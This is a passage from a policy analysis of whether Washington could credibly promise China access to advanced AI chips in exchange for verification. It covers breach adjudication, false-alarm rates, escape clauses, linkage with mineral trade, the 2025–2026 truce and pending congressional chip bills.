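Compliance may also reveal new reasons for punishment. In the 1990s Iraq admitted only as much about its weapons programs as it thought its opponents already knew. Saddam Hussein eventually told his advisers that the choice was "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors," and Iraq stopped making concessions. The United States and Britain handled Libya better in 2003. They privately shared intelligence on its nuclear purchases to show Muammar Qaddafi that he would give away little by admitting to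 them. Before a chip deal, Washington could tell Beijing which smuggled chips it already knew about and promise not to punish China for them.

Eight years later, American and British aircraft helped overthrow Qaddafi, so the assurance did not last. Iran still made a nuclear deal with the United States in 2015, which Pauly takes as evidence that a government can overcome a reputation for breaking its word.

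One of Pauly's cases is an American export control. In 1941 the United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil, and Franklin Roosevelt restricted sales in a way meant to keep Japan uncertain. Japan offered significant concessions on August 28, and on September 3 Roosevelt added two conditions. On November 26, after further talks, he made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and went to war. Pauly accepts that theories of coercion cannot fully explain the choices of a fanatical, militaristic government. A chip cutoff would also leave China less desperate, because its installed chips would keep working. But if each Chinese concession led to a new American condition, China could also conclude that the restrictions would continue whatever it did.

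### Who would decide that China had cheated?

Conditional revocation requires someone to establish that a breach has occurred. If BIS did this alone, as it could now, it could act within hours and use secret intelligence. But China could not tell a genuine finding from a pretext, so it would see little difference between this arrangement and discretionary revocation.

A joint commission with equal numbers from each country could examine the data. It might settle routine questions well, such as whether 40 chips that have stopped responding are broken or missing. On a serious charge its members would probably vote along national lines, so the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. If deliveries continued after a tie, China could veto any penalty. If they stopped, Washington could end the deal whenever it liked by telling its members to find a breach.

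A neutral body could avoid ties, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) is one model. According to *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001), a WTO member can impose punishment only after the dispute procedure has produced a finding, and governments often settle first. Waiting for a finding would matter more with chips. If a deal supplied 100,000 chips a year and deliveries continued during a six-month inquiry, a cheating buyer would receive another 50,000. A neutral body would also need access to sensitive Chinese data, and Washington might refuse to show the body American intelligence.

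The supplier and a neutral body could divide the work of enforcement. BIS might be allowed to hold back deliveries for 60 days on its own authority. If the neutral body did not find a breach in that time, Washington would have to release the chips. It could therefore delay deliveries for two months on the basis of secret intelligence, but to end the deal it would need evidence that it was willing to show the neutral body.

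China would also need a way to appeal, which current law on license revocation does not clearly provide. A second panel could check the facts and whether the penalty was proportionate, since an employee stealing ten chips is far less serious than a ministry moving 10,000 to a military base. If an appeal succeeds, the supplier should make up the missed deliveries, because otherwise a false accusation would still have deprived China of chips.

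### What false alarms would do to an honest buyer

Some alarms would be false. Suppose 100,000 chips are meant to report their location every month, and one in 10,000 fails to report because of a broken part or a network fault. Ten reports would then be missing every month without any cheating. A deal would therefore have to specify how many chips must stop reporting, and for how long, before anyone treats the missing reports as a possible breach.

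Even rare false alarms are dangerous if they end the deal automatically. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, a compliant buyer would have only about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of keeping access for ten years. If a cutoff required two independent alarms in the same year, each with a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, the yearly risk would fall to 0.25 percent, and the buyer's chance of keeping access for ten years would rise to about 98 percent.

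The two alarms must be independent, but a power failure could interrupt both a location check and a meter that records how much computing a chip does. If half of all false alarms had a cause that set off both systems, the ten-year figure would drop to about 0.77.

A two-alarm rule also makes cheating safer. If each system had a 0.9 chance of catching a cheater, the chance that both would is 0.81, well above the level needed to deter the buyer in the earlier example. If each had only a 0.6 chance, the chance that both would is 0.36, and the buyer would cheat. Punishing on a single alarm would then deter better. So the two-alarm rule probably suits location checks, which are fairly reliable, more than checks on what the chips are computing.

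The supplier could also suspend deliveries after an alarm and stop them for longer only after a confirmed breach. If each false alarm stopped deliveries for three months, a compliant buyer would lose a little over 1 percent of its supply on average.

Penalties for confirmed breaches should also end at some point. Pauly cites Andrew Miller's finding that attacks on civilians fell after the International Criminal Court indicted people linked to armed groups, but returned to their earlier level if the indictments stayed in place. Governments find it hard to lift penalties because doing so seems to reward an adversary. From 2009 to 2019, the US Treasury's sanctions office added about twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. Pauly suggests time limits, so that penalties expire unless renewed. For chips, a suspension might lapse after a year if inspectors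 had found no further breach.

### Leaving without breaking the deal

Washington may want to stop supplying chips even when China has not cheated, for example during a crisis over Taiwan. Trade agreements handle similar situations with escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations without violating the agreement.

Rosendorff and Milner model two governments that agree on a penalty for using an escape clause, then repeatedly set their trade barriers under political pressure that neither can predict. A government under unusual pressure can protect an industry for a while, pay the penalty and return to cooperation with its reputation intact. The other government accepts this because it may need the clause itself one day. They find that escape clauses become more useful as political uncertainty grows. Escape clauses can also make an agreement easier to reach, because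 the initial terms are less permanent.

The penalty for pausing chip supply has to be the right size. Suppose a pause is worth 1 to Washington in an ordinary year and 6 in a crisis. With a penalty of 0.5, Washington would pause every year, while with a penalty of 3 it would pause only in a crisis. With a penalty of 10, it would never use the clause, and might abandon the whole deal if a crisis were bad enough.

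Under the older rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or face equivalent retaliation. Similarly, in a chip deal, China could suspend inspections while deliveries were paused and receive extra chips afterward. That would be poor compensation early in the deal, when China would have disclosed a lot but received few chips, so the supplier's penalty for pausing deliveries should be largest then.

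The comparison has limits. The model assumes two identical countries, each of which may need the clause, but only one side of a chip deal supplies chips. A trade dispute over steel usually ends, but a crisis that led Washington to stop supplying chips might leave neither side willing to resume the deal. Rosendorff and Milner also note that some arms control agreements, including the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, lack such a clause.

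### When every reason is a security reason

A deal could list the permitted grounds for a cutoff, but Washington would probably insist that national security be one of them. It could then justify almost any cutoff on that ground, since it already controls these chips for security reasons.

Rosendorff and Milner describe how governments use antidumping duties, which penalize imports sold at unfairly low prices, as a substitute for the trade-law escape clause because the duties are less burdensome to use. If a chip deal had an escape clause with a penalty and a security exception without one, Washington would have a strong incentive to choose the exception. China would also find it hard to judge whether Washington's security concern was genuine, especially if it rested on secret intelligence. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*,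 build this difficulty into their model by assuming that each government has private information about the political pressure it faces.

A regulator can later interpret even specific wording more broadly. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by lawyers, notes that the rule did not expressly cover renting out computing power. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. But in November 2026 BIS said the 2023 rule had covered rentals all along. On that reading, a Chinese company that had relied on the earlier advice had been using a prohibited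 service for three years.

The new rule also lets BIS require a license by telling a company that there is an "unacceptable risk" of restricted data-center use (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If a chip deal allowed cutoffs for unacceptable risk, its other listed grounds for a cutoff would hardly matter. A condition such as "more than 500 chips missing for 30 days" would be much harder to stretch, because both sides could count the chips.

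The deal could also impose the same penalty on Washington for every cutoff made without a confirmed breach. Washington could still cite national security and keep its evidence secret, but inspections would stop and it would owe China the agreed compensation. China would not need to know whether the stated reason was genuine, because the penalty would discourage Washington from using a weak one.

### Should a promise to China bind Washington at all?

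Some Americans who want tighter export controls would reject even this much constraint. They can argue that a binding promise would do the most damage as war approached, when Washington would most want to stop supply. China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips, and no court could stop it. Voters who elected a president to take a harder line on China could also find that the previous president had signed away the means to do it.

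If chips help China's military more than verification helps the United States, Washington should not sell them under either kind of license. Revoking a license stops future shipments but doesn't recover chips already delivered. A revocable license may make sales look safer than they are, because Washington can believe it is still in control while the chips accumulate in China.

Even if the sales are acceptable, China will offer less verification in return for a promise that leaves Washington discretion. Suppose Washington has a 10 percent chance each year of wanting to cut off a compliant China, and continuing to supply it would then do Washington 20 units of harm. A binding promise would do 2 units of harm a year on average. If it persuaded China to accept inspections worth 5 units a year instead of location reports worth 1, Washington would gain 4 units a year in verification and should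 make the promise. If the harm in a crisis were 50 units, the promise would do 5 units of harm a year, more than the gain, and Washington should refuse.

An escape clause would change the second result. With a penalty of 6, Washington could stop supply in a crisis, and the penalty would average only 0.6 a year. China would probably accept only less intrusive inspections, because it could lose access even without cheating. The deal would still be worthwhile for Washington if the inspections were worth more than 1.6 a year. Opponents of sales who expect a crisis with China in most years would reject it, because Washington would incur the penalty almost every year.

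## Does linking chips to trade, minerals and other issues make the promise firmer?

Washington and Beijing could put tariffs, farm goods and minerals into the same agreement as chips and inspections, so that a government that broke its word on chips would lose something else it wanted. This is called issue linkage, which *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast, 2012) defines as "the simultaneous negotiation of multiple issues for joint settlement." The two governments have been doing something like it since October 2025, when they traded tariff relief for supplies of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets.

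### Making a deal worth signing, and costly to break

Linking issues can persuade governments to sign when neither issue alone would. In 1979 the economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett explained how each side can give way on the matter it cares less about, so that neither has to pay the other cash. In the earlier example, with a 25 percent yearly risk of a cutoff, China gained 9.2 from American chips but lost 12 by accepting verification first, so it refused. Suppose Washington added a tariff cut worth 4 to China after allowing for the chance that Washington would withdraw it. China would then come out ahead by 1.2. If Washington lost only 1 from the tariff cut, it could well come out ahead too.

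Adding issues can also wreck a deal, as the negotiation scholar James Sebenius pointed out in 1983. If Beijing insisted that the package include limits on American arms sales to Taiwan, Washington could lose more than it hoped to gain from inspections.

A larger package makes the promise of chips more believable only if Washington would lose the rest of the package by breaking that promise. Otherwise, a tariff cut included in the package is another concession that a president can take back.

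Some evidence suggests that linkage helps states both sign and keep agreements. Its effect had been hard to measure because archives of signed treaties leave out the talks that failed. Poast combined data he collected on failed alliance negotiations with a database of alliance treaties, then matched talks that included an offer of trade terms with similar talks that did not. Among alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, such an offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points. He also looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Their alliances are a hard test because a buffer state is easy to invade and its allies are tempted to abandon it. Allies broke treaties with trade provisions less often, and the buffer states in those alliances suffered fewer invasions and occupations.

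These results are encouraging, but governments that negotiate an alliance usually want to help each other, while the United States and China would be trying to restrain each other. Matching also corrects only for differences researchers can measure, and governments that already trusted each other may have been more willing to add trade terms.

Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied how linkage changes domestic politics. Governments find it hard to open farm trade because farm lobbies resist, but tying it to other goods gives industries that want to export a reason to push back. Davis found support for this in American negotiations with Japan and the European Union, and argues that linkage works better when an international institution makes it credible. A promise of chips to China has few American defenders besides the companies that sell them. If cutting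 off the chips would also end Chinese purchases of soybeans and Boeing aircraft, farmers and Boeing would have a reason to defend the promise.

But those defenders might not care about verification. Lee (2023) describes this problem in the environmental clauses of American trade agreements. Businesses accept the clauses to win activists' support before ratification, then have reason not to want them enforced, because enforcement disrupts trade. In a chip package, exporters could behave the same way. If inspectors found 5,000 chips missing in Shenzhen, companies selling aircraft and soybeans would press Washington to overlook it. Linkage would then protect China's supply of chips partly by weakening the penalty for cheating.

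### How one deal can hold up another

In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston found that competing in several markets can help firms keep prices high. This can happen when the firms have more than enough reason to cooperate in one market, because each can then threaten to end cooperation everywhere if the other cheats in a market where cooperation is fragile.

By the same arithmetic, a government with a discount factor of 0.4 would break the chip deal in the single-issue game, where the payoffs are 4 a year while the deal holds, 7 in the year of cheating and 1 a year afterward. It would gain 3 at once and lose 3 in each later year, but those losses are worth only 2 today (3 × 0.4/0.6).

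The two governments could also make a minerals deal, in which China keeps exporting gallium and Washington keeps tariffs down. Suppose Washington again gains 4 a year while this deal holds and 1 a year after it ends, but only 4.5 in the year it cheats, because a few months of extra tariff revenue are worth little.

| Arrangement | Gain from cheating now | Value today of later losses | Does Washington keep its word? |
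|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 3 | 2 | No |
| Minerals alone | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| Both, linked | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |

Washington would lose 1.5 more than it gained by breaking the minerals deal, but gain 1 more than it lost by breaking the chip deal, so linking the two makes keeping both the better choice. If the minerals deal were as tempting to break as the chip deal, linking them would change nothing, because Washington would gain 6 by breaking both and lose only 4.

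The drawback of linking the deals is that anything that ends one ends both. Let *u* be the yearly chance that a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan, ends both deals. Washington keeps its word only if 6/(1 − 0.4(1 − *u*)) is at least 9.5, so *u* can be no higher than about 8 percent. Above that, the chip deal fails and ends the minerals deal too, although the minerals deal alone would have survived a yearly risk of up to 64 percent.

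A more patient Washington, with a discount factor of 0.9, would tolerate far more quarrels and keep the linked deals until *u* reached about 59 percent. But the buyer's problem would remain. If chips alone carried a 10 percent yearly risk of a cutoff, tying them to a trade relationship with its own 15 percent yearly risk would lower China's chance of keeping access for four years from 66 to 34 percent, unless the link also made a chip cutoff less likely.

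If a chips-only deal had a 25 percent risk of collapsing, linkage would have to cut that risk below about 12 percent for China to gain from a package that also had a 15 percent risk of collapsing over something else. That is a large reduction, but it could be possible if Washington badly needed the minerals.

### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China has used minerals to respond to American chip controls since at least December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these minerals in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip curbs.

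In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, China placed export controls on seven rare earths. US and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods briefly passed 100 percent. According to The Standard's *Trump's new tariffs aim to prise global trade from China's grip*, China used its hold on rare-earth refining to show that it could halt industries from cars to defense. In October, China announced much wider controls.

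Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China would suspend its October controls worldwide, issue general licenses for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and buy at least 25 million metric tons of soybeans a year through 2028. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

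The suspension of the affiliates rule is the best evidence that counter-leverage can get the United States to loosen an export control. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) reports that Beijing described the suspension as what it got for pausing its controls on rare-earth magnets. Washington had written the rule for security reasons but still traded it away within weeks of China's new controls.

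AI chips appear nowhere in the fact sheet. Trump's decision in December to allow H200 sales followed the truce, and improved relations may have contributed, but neither government has published a promise that made those sales part of the deal. If Washington revoked the H200 licenses, Beijing would have no agreed text to cite.

### Three summits, and no forum for chips

The leaders met again in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. In May they created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, the two countries' closest equivalent to the institutions in Davis's argument. But according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Board of Trade manages trade in "non-sensitive goods," which excludes advanced chips, and the Board of Investment is a forum for discussion. The fact sheet includes no procedure for deciding whether either side has broken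 a promise.

In September, the United States and China set up a separate forum for AI, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to discuss risks and benefits. They also agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthroughs but valued working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Officials could raise verification in the AI dialogue and tariffs in the Board of Trade, but neither was set up to trade chips for inspections.

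The September summit also extended the truce, which had been due to lapse in November, to January 10, 2027. Both sides had fallen short of what the other wanted. NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026) reports that China bought $3.9 billion of American farm goods in the first seven months of 2026, against a pledge in May of at least $17 billion a year, not counting soybeans. The comparison is a little harsh, because the pledge for 2026 covered only part of the year and most of those seven months came before it or soon after, but the pace was still far too slow to meet the pledge.

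Some of the delay may be deliberate. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), a machine-edited digest of news reports, quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, as saying that China has learned to fulfill its side of a promise step by step, which leaves it with leverage if Washington takes a harder line. The digest also reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war escalated. Beijing would probably treat verification similarly, disclosing a little after each delivery of chips.

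### What happened when Washington tightened chip controls

Linkage was tested in November 2026, when the BIS remote-access rule took effect on the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the two leaders had reached and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

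Beijing could have retaliated by letting its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban expire on November 27. Instead, on November 24 the ministry extended the pause to January 27, 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the pause also covers superhard materials and stricter reviews of graphite, while the ban on exports to American military users has remained in force throughout.

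So Washington tightened chip controls without losing mineral supplies. Beijing may have decided that its main weapon, rare-earth controls, was too severe a response. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that reimposing those controls would wreck the truce, and China also risked losing tariff relief. A government with only one very large penalty may let moderate breaches pass, much as courts would convict few people of parking offenses if the sentence were two years in prison.

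Another explanation is that chips were never part of the bargain. The Commerce Ministry cited a consensus between the leaders, but the published terms of the truce do not cover remote access, and Washington could say that it had kept every written promise. Linked penalties work only if both sides agree on which acts trigger them. Beijing may also care less about American chips than about tariffs, which would be consistent with its own limits on H200 imports.

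China's new pause in its ban on critical mineral exports lasts two months, while the previous one lasted a year. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the new pause roughly matches the expiry of the tariff deal (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026), which is a simpler explanation for the shorter period than a warning. On November 30 China also announced export controls on certain robots and their parts, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026). The ministry cited national security and did not present the controls as a response to the chip rule.

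The truce may have restrained Washington a little. The rule targeted data centers abroad and did not affect the H200 licenses for China. In Shenzhen, Trump seemed keen to distinguish the most advanced chips from the weaker ones that American companies may sell. No official has said that fear for the mineral supply was the reason, and the administration had other reasons to keep those sales.

### Would chips become hostage to other quarrels?

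If Washington and Beijing had tied chip access to the truce, a buyer in China would have had several reasons to worry about losing that access by the end of November. On November 25 the Trump administration proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess factory capacity. China's rate would be 20 percent, on top of about 25 percent from Trump's first term. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the 20 percent rate would rise to 40 percent if the truce broke down. Members of Congress were close to a deal to ban Chinese cars, and one senator had introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status. Washington also wanted two detained Americans freed, and Xi used the Shenzhen meeting to press Trump on Taiwan.

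None of these disputes concerns what chips are doing in a Chinese data center. Several also fall due at about the same time.

| Date in January 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 10 | The tariff truce expires, and so does China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls |
| January 19 | Comments close on the BIS remote-access rule |
| January 25 | The US holds a hearing on the proposed tariffs |
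| January 27 | China's pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends |

A new Congress takes office the same month. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told NDTV that Democrats were signaling a push for stricter chip controls and that Beijing sensed "a storm coming." Analysts expected the leaders to extend the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Courts can also undo part of a linked deal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had imposed in 2025, which were among those Washington had been offering to lower (WPXI, *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back*, 2026). If a president offered tariff relief in exchange for inspections in China, a court could strike down the tariffs, and Beijing would then get the relief whether or not it let the inspectors in.

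The truce has nevertheless survived disputes including the court ruling, the chip rule and the new tariff plan. After the November summit, Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told The Standard that both sides wanted a deal. So the yearly risk of collapse may be lower than the list of quarrels suggests. But one year is little basis for an estimate, and much of the truce's stability has rested on two people. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump has about two years left in office, half the normal life of an export license.

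### Could retaliation do the work of trust?

Beijing does not have to believe a president's promise if it can retaliate strongly enough to deter the United States from breaking it. Minerals are well suited to this. In 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times. However, its share of mined antimony was only 36 percent.

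How soon China's retaliation hurts matters as much as how much it hurts. Washington keeps a deal on chips alone if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If China answered a cutoff with a minerals ban that cost Washington 2 a year, starting the next year, that threshold would fall to 0.375. If the ban hurt in the same year as the cutoff, the threshold would fall to about 0.17, because Washington would lose most of its gain from the cutoff. A year's stockpile of gallium would delay the harm and raise the threshold back to 0.375. Before a deal, Beijing should watch American mineral reserves, since a sudden build-up could mean that Washington was preparing to cut off chips.

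China's leverage from minerals will also shrink. American officials are urging other countries to find new suppliers, and each Chinese ban gives mining companies elsewhere more reason to invest, just as American chip controls have pushed customers toward Huawei. If new mines reduced the yearly cost of a ban from 2 to 0.5, the threshold would go back up to about 0.46. A country that has built its own gallium plants will be slow to close them.

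Another weakness of retaliation as a safeguard for honest buyers is that dishonest buyers can use it too. If inspectors proved that China had moved 10,000 chips to a military base and Washington stopped deliveries, China could threaten a gallium ban, and Washington might back down. To reduce this risk, the agreement could bar China from restricting minerals if the neutral body that would rule on chip breaches confirmed that China had cheated. China could still impose its ban without breaking the agreement if Washington cut off chips without such a finding.

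The two governments could also make the link one-way. An unjustified chip cutoff would free China to withhold minerals, but a dispute about soybeans or rare earths would not affect chip deliveries. China would keep its deterrent and escape most of the hostage problem, and Pauly's advice to give each demand its own penalty would hold for everything except a broken promise on chips. This works only if Washington is patient enough to keep the chip deal on its own merits in ordinary years. At a discount factor of 0.4, Washington is not patient enough, and China would lose its chips soon after the first serious quarrel over minerals, even if the agreement kept the two issues separate.

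## Could an act of Congress secure the offer?

Mineral bans and linked deals would hurt Washington if it broke its promise. An act of Congress could instead prevent any one person from deciding to break it. Congress has worked on chip sales to China since 2025, but the bills that have come closest to passing would restrict sales, and none of them would make it harder for the government to halt sales.

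### Why a law is harder to break than a license

In political science, a veto player is anyone whose consent is needed to change a policy. Chip licensing has roughly one, the executive branch. But repealing a law takes majorities in the House and Senate, usually 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

A crisis over Taiwan could turn the House, the Senate and the president against China's access to chips in the same week, so their decisions would not be independent. If they were independent, and each had a one-in-four chance each year of wanting to end access, all three would want it in only about one year in 64. The buyer in the earlier example, who refused verification once the yearly risk of a cutoff passed one in six, would accept at that risk. But if a Taiwan crisis had a 10 percent chance of happening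 each year, the yearly risk of repeal would be close to 10 percent, however many people had to agree.

The classic historical case is England after 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe a Crown that had forced its subjects to lend to it and had suspended repayment of its debts in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise money, and lenders trusted him more because he had less power to cheat them. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. England was at war for most of those years and needed the money, so the timing alone doesn't prove that lenders' trust caused the increase. The political scientist David Stasavage has argued that lenders' confidence also depended on which party controlled Parliament, and was higher under the Whigs, who were closer to the lenders.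 Neither party in Congress is similarly close to Chinese chip buyers.

No Congress can bind the next one, so a later majority can repeal any promise. The president may also be able to get around the promise by using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows him to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block trade with the country concerned. Orders under the act commonly override earlier contracts and licenses. A law that promised chips to China without mentioning emergency powers would leave the president almost as free as he is now.

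### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The GAIN AI Act would have made American chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It passed the Senate in October 2025, but the final defense bill for fiscal 2026 left it out, according to Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025). The national security law site Lawfare attributes the omission to lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. The bill's sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks, still claims a partial victory. His office maintains in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the January 2026 rule on H200 sales incorporated the bill's core principles.

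In 2026 the sponsors of three other bills, some introduced the year before, tried to attach them all to the next National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy.

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a Chinese buyer |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips and put Congress on notice of licenses for the rest | Must qualify again for every license |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to carry a mechanism that detects diversion | Accepts tracking with any purchase |
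| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China | Finds it harder to replace American chips |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January. All three bills went into a Senate version of the defense bill in July, but that version stalled over the war in Iran. A Senate motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House passed its own bill 216 to 212 on July 22 (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), but that bill had no comparable chip provisions (Kasanmascheff 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

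In September, Nvidia and AMD urged the administration to get the provisions removed or changed. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Similar lobbying had worked in 2025. But the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers, and the scandal around Jensen Huang broke in the same weeks. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

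People familiar with the negotiations told the reporter Maggie Eastland that on December 3 the sponsors won the agreement of the last committee chairman they needed. The negotiators had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The administration had not endorsed the bills, although The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips in data centers abroad. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the bills will probably become law in some form.

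The length of the ban on the best chips is uncertain. *Tech* (2026), a press article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says the Senate cut it from two years to 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a later draft that would make it permanent, while Eastland, writing after them, gives "at least 18 months." An 18-month ban would let the next president offer better chips, but a permanent one would require a new law first.

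### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would treat existing promises

The fullest text is Brian Mast's June proposal, which appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under it, BIS would have to refuse every license for chips with a total processing performance of 21,000 or more. It could still license the H200, at a little under 16,000, under stricter conditions.

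The ban would also cover any data-center chip that went on sale after January 1, 2026, with a score of 4,800 or more. A new chip with a third of the H200's performance could therefore be illegal to sell to China while the H200 stayed legal. BIS could change these limits only after at least two years and with a majority vote of an interagency committee. During that time, Washington could not promise China regular upgrades, whatever inspections China accepted.

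The bill would prohibit general licenses for the chips that stayed legal. That would rule out the simplest version of an access-for-verification offer, in which BIS grants a standing approval to a Chinese data center that has passed inspection. BIS would also have to send each proposed license to two congressional committees, along with several certifications, including one that the deal has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities.

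This is the closest any of the bills comes to trading access for verification. On-chip checks and inspections would give BIS evidence for its certification, so a buyer who accepted them would have a better chance of a license. But BIS would have to certify what a company will never do, which nobody can verify. It would also have to certify that the sale did not harm America's lead over China in installed computing power, which would be even harder. Every H200 that reaches China raises China's total without raising America's, so an honest official could certify a small shipment at most.

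The bill would also cancel every license for these chips that BIS had already granted to Chinese buyers. It makes no exception for companies that complied with their license conditions and offers them no compensation. BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips by May, and many of those not yet delivered would need a new license. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong could be stuck there as well. If distributors still own them, handing them to a company such as ByteDance would probably count as a transfer that needs a license.

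Under a temporary ban, BIS would have to deny each new application within a business day until two weeks after the Commerce Department had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for that strategy, so the department could finish it in a month if it wanted to sell, or keep the ban in place by leaving it unfinished. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, contains the same cancellation and temporary ban. Banks' summary of the July version mentions neither, so the final law may be milder.

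The same House text contains a firmer promise to American companies. Cloud companies that BIS designates as "trusted United States persons" could send advanced chips to most countries without a license. They would have to meet security standards, keep most of their computing power in the United States, limit ownership by countries of concern to 10 percent and submit to annual audits or attestations. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, one advocacy group praises the bill for pairing congressional oversight with faster exports to allies. So Congress knows how to draft a law that grants access in return for inspection, although even this provision has no rule for when BIS may revoke a designation.

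### Would a license that survived review be safer?

Under the House text, Congress would have 30 days to block a license, or 60 if it received the application at the height of summer. A license that passed this review would arguably be more dependable than one BIS granted without it, because Congress would have seen the license and let it stand.

How much Beijing could learn from this depends on how easily Congress could have objected. The procedure follows the one for large foreign arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A resolution would have to be "enacted," so the president could veto it, and he would usually want to protect a license that his own administration had proposed. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at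 least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

A license's survival is good evidence that Congress accepts it only if a hostile Congress would probably have blocked it. Suppose Beijing thinks Congress is equally likely to be hostile to a license or content with it. If a hostile Congress could block a license only one time in ten, a license that survived would lower Beijing's estimate that Congress was hostile from 50 percent to about 47 percent. If blocking took only a simple majority and a hostile Congress succeeded nine times in ten, survival would lower the estimate to about 9 percent. Survival under the Senate bill of April would be even weaker evidence, since the bill has the 30-day wait but no special procedure for blocking a license.

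After the thirty days, the House text would not limit BIS's power to revoke the license or Congress's power to pass an ordinary law. The certification might make revocation embarrassing for the officials who signed it. But if a newspaper reported that the buyer had supplied the army, those officials would have a strong reason to revoke at once, before Congress asked why they had signed.

When the bill first appeared, the activist Laura Loomer objected that it would let a Democratic House approve chip sales to China or delay Trump's restrictions. She was wrong on the first point, because the bill lets Congress block a license but not approve one. A vote to approve would help China more than a power to block. Members who had voted on the record for a specific deal would find it harder to attack later, and Beijing could see how much support the deal had.

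### Tracking and tools

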